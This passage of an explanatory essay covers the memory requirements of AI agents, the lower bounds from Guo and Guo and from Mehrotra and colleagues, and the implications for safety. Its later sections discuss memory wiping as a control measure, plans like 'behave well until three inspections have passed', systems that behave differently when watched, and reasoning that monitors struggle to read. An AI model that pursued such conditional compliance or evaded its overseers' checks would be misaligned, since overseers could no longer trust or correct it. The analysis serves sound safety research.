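In half the steps of the first task, the model only has to repeat a number it has just received, so its accuracy can't fall far below 50 percent. Accuracy on the sums falls much further because errors carry over into later sums. In one run with 12 results supplied, the model made no arithmetic errors, but it made 19 errors because an input was missing and 26 more because it correctly added numbers that were already wrong.

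To check that missing information caused the errors, the researchers restored the missing number at the affected recall steps. Accuracy across four models rose from 11.3 percent to 100 percent, while inserting an irrelevant number of the same length reduced it to 0. This test is not very demanding, because the missing number is the answer. The initial 11.3 percent is far higher than guessing among 10,000 numbers would produce, probably because a recent recall step had sometimes returned the same number, leaving it in view under another label.

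A second test on the sums is more convincing, because the model still has to calculate after it gets the missing inputs back. The agent had room for 16 results, which is exactly enough, but the software discarded whichever result had gone unused for longest. Accuracy was 41 percent, compared with 93 percent when the software kept the latest 16. Restoring the missing results raised accuracy to 93 percent, but when irrelevant numbers were supplied instead, it was only 44 percent. So an agent with enough storage can still fail if the software keeps the wrong results.

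The link is harder to establish in real work. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated how much file content each of 3,592 runs by OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, had to keep available. After they adjusted for task length and difficulty, runs with a higher peak estimate were not significantly more likely to fail. But the estimate includes only content that the run later used and that connects to a known solution. It is zero for a run that never opened the relevant files, so the result is little evidence of how much content a run actually needed.

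### Reading a log or reading its state

*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) examines whether a model does better with the full history or with an explicit record of the current state. The paper uses a log of decisions that grant or withdraw permission for six services to write to four resources. The decisions come from three ranked sources, and a lower-ranked source can't override a higher-ranked source's decision while it is in force. Permissions can also expire, come from group membership, or depend on an open "change window".

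They prove that the Myhill–Nerode minimum holds for any memory that updates event by event and never makes an error, even if it updates at random. If no permission expires, the memory must distinguish six cases for each of the 24 pairs of service and resource:

- no decision is in force;
- one of the two higher-ranked sources has withdrawn permission;
- one of the three sources has granted it.

A withdrawal by the lowest-ranked source is equivalent to no decision, because any later grant can override it. Groups and change windows add 48 yes-or-no facts, so the minimum is

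24 log₂ 6 + 48 ≈ 110 bits.

With expiry times of up to 275 events, it is between 270 and 281 bits. A log of 256 events takes about 7,000 tokens.

Ignoring groups and windows, one bit per pair would be enough to list who has permission now. The other 1.6 bits record which source made the decision. They never appear in an answer, but the agent needs them if another source later tries to reverse the decision.

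Guo and Guo tested models on pairs of logs that differed only in the order or one detail of the deciding events, and that difference reversed the right answer. A model that always approves or always refuses therefore scores 50 percent. The state was a list of current facts, which the model still had to combine. In the first three rows of the table, an exact replay of the log produced that list. In the last two rows, a model interpreted each event and a fixed rule applied the updates.

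| Model | Events | Accuracy from the log | Accuracy from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 256 | 48% | 85% |
| phi-4 | 256 | 51% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 256 | 55% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 256 | 95% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 87% | 99% |

These failures come from how well the models read the full log, which contains everything they need, so the theorem doesn't explain them. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, lost little at 256 events, and its gap at 1,024 events was 12 points in the first run and 9 in the second. These are open models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle longer logs. The state is still much shorter than the log, with about one-twentieth as many tokens at 1,024 events.

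The comparison also favours the state because the researchers knew in advance which facts mattered and wrote the update rule to track them. At 256 events, a retrieval system did just as well by keeping the whole log and selecting the relevant lines once it had the question. An agent summarising an open-ended project has no such rule and does not know in advance which questions its summary will need to answer.

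### Omitted, stale and misread entries

When Qwen2.5-14B kept its own record, it left out facts that it later needed. Guo and Guo had it rewrite the record every 16 events, with a limit of 256 tokens, which can hold more than 4,000 bits. The final records averaged only 171 tokens, but just 8 of 80 mentioned the service and resource named in the final question, and accuracy was no better than chance. The model had dropped entries that it classified as inactive, and later rewrites did not restore them.

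The model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 event lines correctly when it saw them one at a time. After 256 events, it answered 80 percent of questions correctly when a fixed rule applied the resulting updates, and 59 percent when it applied the same updates itself.

Information can also go missing before the model sees it. In nearly a third of 67,074 recorded OpenHands runs, the software truncated at least one file view. An agent can sometimes rebuild a missing result from earlier ones, but it may have to rebuild those first. In Mehrotra and colleagues' most densely connected tasks, rebuilding a result took about 45 calculations on average if the agent reused intermediate results, and about 11 billion if it didn't. In 19 of the 88 trials where models chose which results to look up, the model stopped before recovering the target.

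Keeping every note avoids omissions, but a search may then return a note that is no longer true. Suppose a log contains m alternating grants and withdrawals for one service, all from sources of the same rank, and a search returns b lines without regard to their order. Swapping the last two events reverses the right answer. If the search returns neither of them, the reader sees the same lines in both cases and must be wrong in one. Guo and Guo show that the search includes one of the two with probability at most 2b/(m − 1), so even a perfect reader has an average error of at least

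1/2 − b/(m − 1).

With four lines, that is 25 percent when there are 17 events and 46 percent when there are 101. Returning the newest lines doesn't always work either. If a high-ranked source makes a decision and lower-ranked sources then try to change it, the newest lines don't count. Keeping the last event that changed each fact always works, but whoever maintains that record has to apply the rules correctly as events arrive.

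How long a misreading lasts depends on the rules for updating the record. If every new decision replaces the old one, the next correctly read event repairs the record. If sources are ranked and the agent mistakes a low-ranked withdrawal for a high-ranked one, that error can block every later correction. Guo and Guo simulated a reader that misses 10 percent of events, reverses 5 percent and gets the source's rank wrong in 6 percent. When a top-ranked decision was followed by two lower-ranked attempts to reverse it, the final answer was wrong 24 percent of the time, rising to 70 percent with 32 attempts. An agent can check for these errors only if it still has the original log.

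## What follows for advanced systems

### Limited state and broad goals

If a goal requires N memory states, a system with fewer can't reliably achieve it, whatever its design. It seems to follow that a language model with no memory between sessions can't pursue a broad, long-term goal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how every call to a model starts from scratch. Apart from its parameters, the model has only its context window, the limited stretch of text it can read at once.

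That window is large compared with most known requirements. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, has a limit of 128,000 tokens according to the guide, and some later models accept far more. At a cautious 10 bits per token, 128,000 tokens hold 1.28 million bits. The table compares that figure with the requirements of several tasks. The last three rows come from Mehrotra and colleagues, who analysed 72,562 recorded runs on three collections of programming tasks and estimated how much earlier text each run had to keep available at its peak.

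| Task | Bits | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Win the flower game with ten targets | 10 | Under 0.001% |
| Track permissions through a log, with no expiry times | 110 | 0.009% |
| Do sums that draw on any of the last 16 results | 213 | 0.02% |
| OpenHands runs, average peak | 45,000 | 3.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified runs, average peak | 90,000 | 7% |
| CoderForge runs, average peak | 731,000 | 57% |

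The first three figures are minimums. The other three are the amounts the agents used, and a correct solution might need less. Only the CoderForge runs come close to filling the context window on average, and an agent that runs out of space there can store information in files.

Broad goals don't always need more memory than narrow ones. "Keep every street lamp in the city working" is broader than "add up these results", but an agent that can see which lamps are broken needs no memory to pursue it.

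An agent can also pursue a long-term goal without remembering earlier sessions. Suppose a programming agent starts afresh every morning with the instruction to fix one failing test. It can see from the failing tests what remains to be done, so it doesn't need to know what it did yesterday. If someone breaks its earlier work, it repairs that too. After 500 mornings, it may have rebuilt the whole program.

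An agent without memory can pursue a goal that depends on past events if those events leave a trace it can see. Suppose the agent has to phone each of 100 customers once, making one call per session, without seeing a call log. If it picks customers at random, it reaches about 63 of them in the first 100 sessions and needs about 519 sessions on average to reach them all, by which time it has phoned many of them several times. A seven-bit counter would solve the problem. So would a calendar, because the agent could phone customer 1 on the first day, customer 2 on the second, and so on. What a system without memory can pursue therefore depends on what it can observe at the start of each session.

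### Restricting memory as a safety measure

The case for restricting memory is that some dangerous behaviour takes time to develop. *Memory as Asset* (2026) argues for giving agents persistent memory because without it they can't develop consistent preferences, learn from past experiences or change their strategies over time. A safety researcher could cite the same limitations as reasons to wipe memory after every session. A system that accumulates nothing can't gradually acquire new aims from its users, or learn over many attempts which checks it can evade.

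Wiping would prevent this as long as nothing outside the system preserved what it had learned. It wouldn't affect preferences that came from training. Those are stored in the parameters, so they are the same at the start of every session and can be perfectly consistent.

Limiting the number of memory states would be a poor way to filter out harmful plans, because a harmful plan can need less memory than ordinary work. "Behave well until three inspections have passed" takes four states, or two bits, while the sums in the table take 213 bits. A limit tight enough to exclude that plan would also exclude nearly all useful tasks. "Behave well until 2030" takes no memory if the system can see the date.

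Limiting the state that agents keep would greatly reduce their performance. *Agent Memory* (2026) lists kinds of agent that rely on state kept across sessions, including assistants that track a user's preferences over weeks and programming agents that keep the context of a project. In one of Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, a model stored 16 labelled values and then answered 48 questions about them. Accuracy was 99.7 percent when the software kept 16 records available and 9.2 percent when it kept two. *RPMem* (2026) tested a learned memory that carries over between sessions, using five language models. On one benchmark, the models scored 5.95 to 20.41 percentage points higher with this memory than with no history or the full history, whichever was better. Each model would therefore have scored at least 5.95 points lower without the learned memory or any history.

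Forgetting can also make an agent less safe. According to *Remember When It Matters* (2026), agents on long tasks may repeat failed actions, lose track of requirements or stop acting on earlier discoveries. For example, an agent that forgets it was told not to touch the customer database is more likely to change or delete data there.

A more selective restriction might work better. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes factual memory, experiential memory (which lets an agent improve from one task to the next) and working memory for the task in progress. A developer could withhold only experiential memory. The agent would repeat old mistakes but could still finish a long task. The restriction would be hard to enforce, though, because a fact such as "the security scan runs on Mondays" can also serve as a lesson.

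None of these restrictions would stop a system from being goal-directed. Suppose a robot's policy lists, for each of 1,000 rooms, the exit on the shortest route to the server room. The robot stores nothing while it acts, but if someone carries it to another floor halfway through its journey, it will set off for the server room again. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also kept no record of the game, and it played at grandmaster level.

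Some definitions of agency would exclude such systems. *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* sorts systems into three classes and puts memoryless ones in the lowest, as merely reactive. That may be a sensible way to use the word "agency", but whoever is responsible for the server room has the same problem whether or not the system counts as an agent.

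Controlling where a system keeps its state may be more useful than controlling how much it has. People can read a transcript or a file of notes, but they can't directly read a hidden vector. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by the use of looped transformers in Astra. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more steps in sequence without writing them down. The experts worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further than Astra does, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project,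 urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

### Readable models and unknown aims

The theorems on world models and memory seem very promising for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. If an agent that succeeds at many goals must encode the effects of its actions, and also needs the belief-like memory that Nayebi derives for partly hidden worlds, then researchers know in advance what to look for.

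The argument also applies to some kinds of deception. If a system behaves well when people are watching and badly when they aren't, its input or memory must differ between the two cases at the moment it acts, for the same reason that an automaton needs separate states for histories that require different actions. A researcher who found that difference could use it as a warning sign.

But a difference can be hard to read. Suppose a robot has to remember whether a sign showed "left" or "right", and it also noticed whether the floor was black or white. One unit in its network could store the floor's colour. A second could be on for "left" with black or "right" with white, and off for the other two combinations. The robot can act perfectly with this code, but if all four combinations are equally likely, neither unit alone gives any information about the sign. A linear probe that reads both units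 can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, although a nonlinear probe could recover the sign every time.

The theorems also don't require an agent to make distinctions that its tasks never test. If a warehouse robot's tasks never depend on whether a person nearby is an adult or a child, it can treat the two alike and still have zero regret. A researcher who looked for the distinction in the robot might find nothing because it isn't there. The theorems require little more when a distinction rarely matters. If it matters in one task out of 10,000, and regret on each task is at most 1, ignoring it adds at most 0.0001 to the robot's average regret. The situations that worry safety researchers most are often rare in training, so the theorems give the weakest guarantees about them.

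Even a complete and readable world model wouldn't reveal what the agent is trying to do. A robot guarding a safe and a robot trying to rob it could have the same floor plan and the same estimates of which doors stick. Harwood and colleagues show that an optimal policy contains the same number of bits about its environment for any reward function that isn't constant, so that number can't be used to tell the guard from the burglar. In the methods that recover a world model from an agent's choices, the experimenter gives the agent each goal, so the results don't indicate which goal it would pursue if nobody gave it one.

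A readable model can still help researchers narrow down an agent's possible goals. Suppose the agent presses a red button instead of a green one. If its model gives red a 90 percent chance of turning on a lamp and green a 60 percent chance, the agent probably wants the lamp on. If its model instead gives red a 30 percent chance and green still 60, the same press suggests that the agent wants the lamp off. Researchers would have to test other explanations separately, such as a preference for red buttons.

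### Search, goals and lookup tables

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very capable system will contain an explicit goal and a search for plans that achieve it. The best reason to expect this is that a short search program can handle an enormous range of new situations, while a lookup table needs a row for each. Training can produce something like this search, as Bush and colleagues found in their Sokoban agent. But good performance alone doesn't prove that a system searches, since a large enough lookup table can perform almost perfectly in any finite environment.

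*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2026, argues that language models show that a system can be capable without much of this structure. In 2019, its author would have predicted that systems with the abilities of early 2026 would be almost uncontrollable optimisers that exploited loopholes everywhere, but that didn't seem to have happened. The post suggests that a language model is a vast collection of shallow circuits, each a calculation short enough to fit into one pass through the network. The circuits share units, so the network can hold far more of them than it otherwise could. It selects which circuits to use based on features of the problem that it can compute quickly and in parallel, much like looking up a row in a table.

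One pass through GPT-3 is shallow only in a relative sense, because it still involves several thousand steps in sequence. Each result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of 12,288 products, which takes about 14 rounds if the hardware adds them in pairs. The model has 96 layers, each with several such operations.

As evidence, the post describes how models tended to approach problems. They often tried one strategy after another and seldom used the details of a failure to devise a complicated new one. When they misbehaved, they seemed to seize an opportunity without hiding the misbehaviour afterwards or making it part of a larger plan. These are one person's impressions from early 2026, and the post doesn't measure how common such behaviour was.

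If the view is right, making a model safe would mostly mean finding and removing bad circuits. The author guesses, with heavy caveats, that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits, few enough for safety training to check nearly all of them. At a billion circuits per second, that would take less than 12 days. But the circuits work together, and a quadrillion circuits form about 5 × 10²⁹ pairs, which would take about 16 trillion years to check at the same speed.

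Several commenters objected along these lines. One pointed out that circuits as simple as single logic gates can be combined into any program, so simple parts don't limit what the whole system can do. Another asked what it would mean for a circuit to be aligned if all it does is add two numbers or recall a fact. Safety training that works circuit by circuit might also fail in situations unlike the training data, where the circuits combine in new ways.

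Commenters also disputed how the post treats memory. It describes the token that a model produces at each pass, worth roughly 10 bits, as a bottleneck between passes. Commenters replied that later passes can also read the network's internal results from earlier ones, even if no token mentions them. The number of layers limits that route but not written reasoning, where 1,000 tokens at 10 bits each add 10,000 bits of state. The author concedes that long chains of thought may make the whole argument moot.

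The post itself raises another problem with the comparison to a table. The number of circuits that provably fit in a network grows polynomially with the network's size, while the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The circuits can cover all those histories only if each applies to a great many of them. Some shallow circuits are that general. Liu and colleagues showed that two layers are enough to compute a robot's position in a corridor after any sequence of moves. But a collection of general rules is much less like a table than the post's title suggests.

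Research on trained models also provides evidence against the idea that they are literal lookup tables. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that findings about the internal computations of language models make it harder to defend comparing them to "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 example of a lookup table that appears intelligent. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a model that learned to write programs for a virtual robot. Early in training it produced random instructions, by the midpoint it had the syntax right, and about three-quarters of the way through it wrote correct programs for more than 90 percent of prompts. According to the article, a huge table could still have achieved this score, so researchers went on to probe the model's internal state.

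Showing that a model doesn't use a lookup table doesn't show that it searches, since a shallow rule can also track a robot's position. A system can also search even if its network doesn't. For example, a program might generate 100 plans with a model, test each in a simulator and carry out the best. That is a search with an explicit goal, whatever circuits the model contains, and someone who examined only the network would miss it.

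### Agents smaller than their world

The lower bounds describe what an agent needs for a particular task. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is always larger than the agent. The paper treats the agent as part of the world it acts in. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that all change colour by the same local rule. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells could be an agent and the rest of the grid its surroundings. A patch of k cells has at most 2ᵏ states, so however large it is, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce.

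An agent of this kind has to approximate whenever its goal depends on more of the world than it can store. Many goals don't depend on that much. For example, the robot with one direction bit can inspect a corridor perfectly, however large the world outside the corridor is.

Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that the best use of limited capacity is to keep learning. Their theorem covers agents that try to maximise a quantity they call interactivity. Interactivity is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so with access to the agent's past. An agent that always outputs 0 scores close to zero because its future is simple, and so does one that acts at random, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. But an agent that endlessly repeats the same 1,000 random-looking bits scores about 1,000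 without learning anything.

No general method can compute this quantity, so the theorem uses a substitute, which is the prediction errors of a predictor that has stopped learning minus those of one that continues. By definition, an agent that stops learning scores zero. The conclusion that such an agent is suboptimal holds for this objective, but it doesn't apply to an agent whose only goal is to deliver coffee in a building that never changes.

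In an experiment, Lewandowski and colleagues rewarded agents for interactivity while letting them observe only their own actions. Deep networks with ordinary nonlinear units couldn't keep their scores up, but deep linear networks could, and larger ones did better. The linear networks' actions formed a gradually changing wave, which a fixed linear rule could predict over short stretches but not over long ones. Continual learning may therefore be difficult for the kind of network that most current systems use, though this was a small artificial task.

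Parameters and internal state are also less distinct in an agent that learns continually. Lewandowski and colleagues count a network's parameters as internal state because their agents update them while acting. If a model with a trillion parameters did this, at 16 bits each, it would have up to 16 trillion bits of internal state, about 12 million times as much as the 128,000-token window. Deleting its transcripts after each session wouldn't erase what it had learned, and anyone who wanted to know what it remembered would have to examine its parameters.
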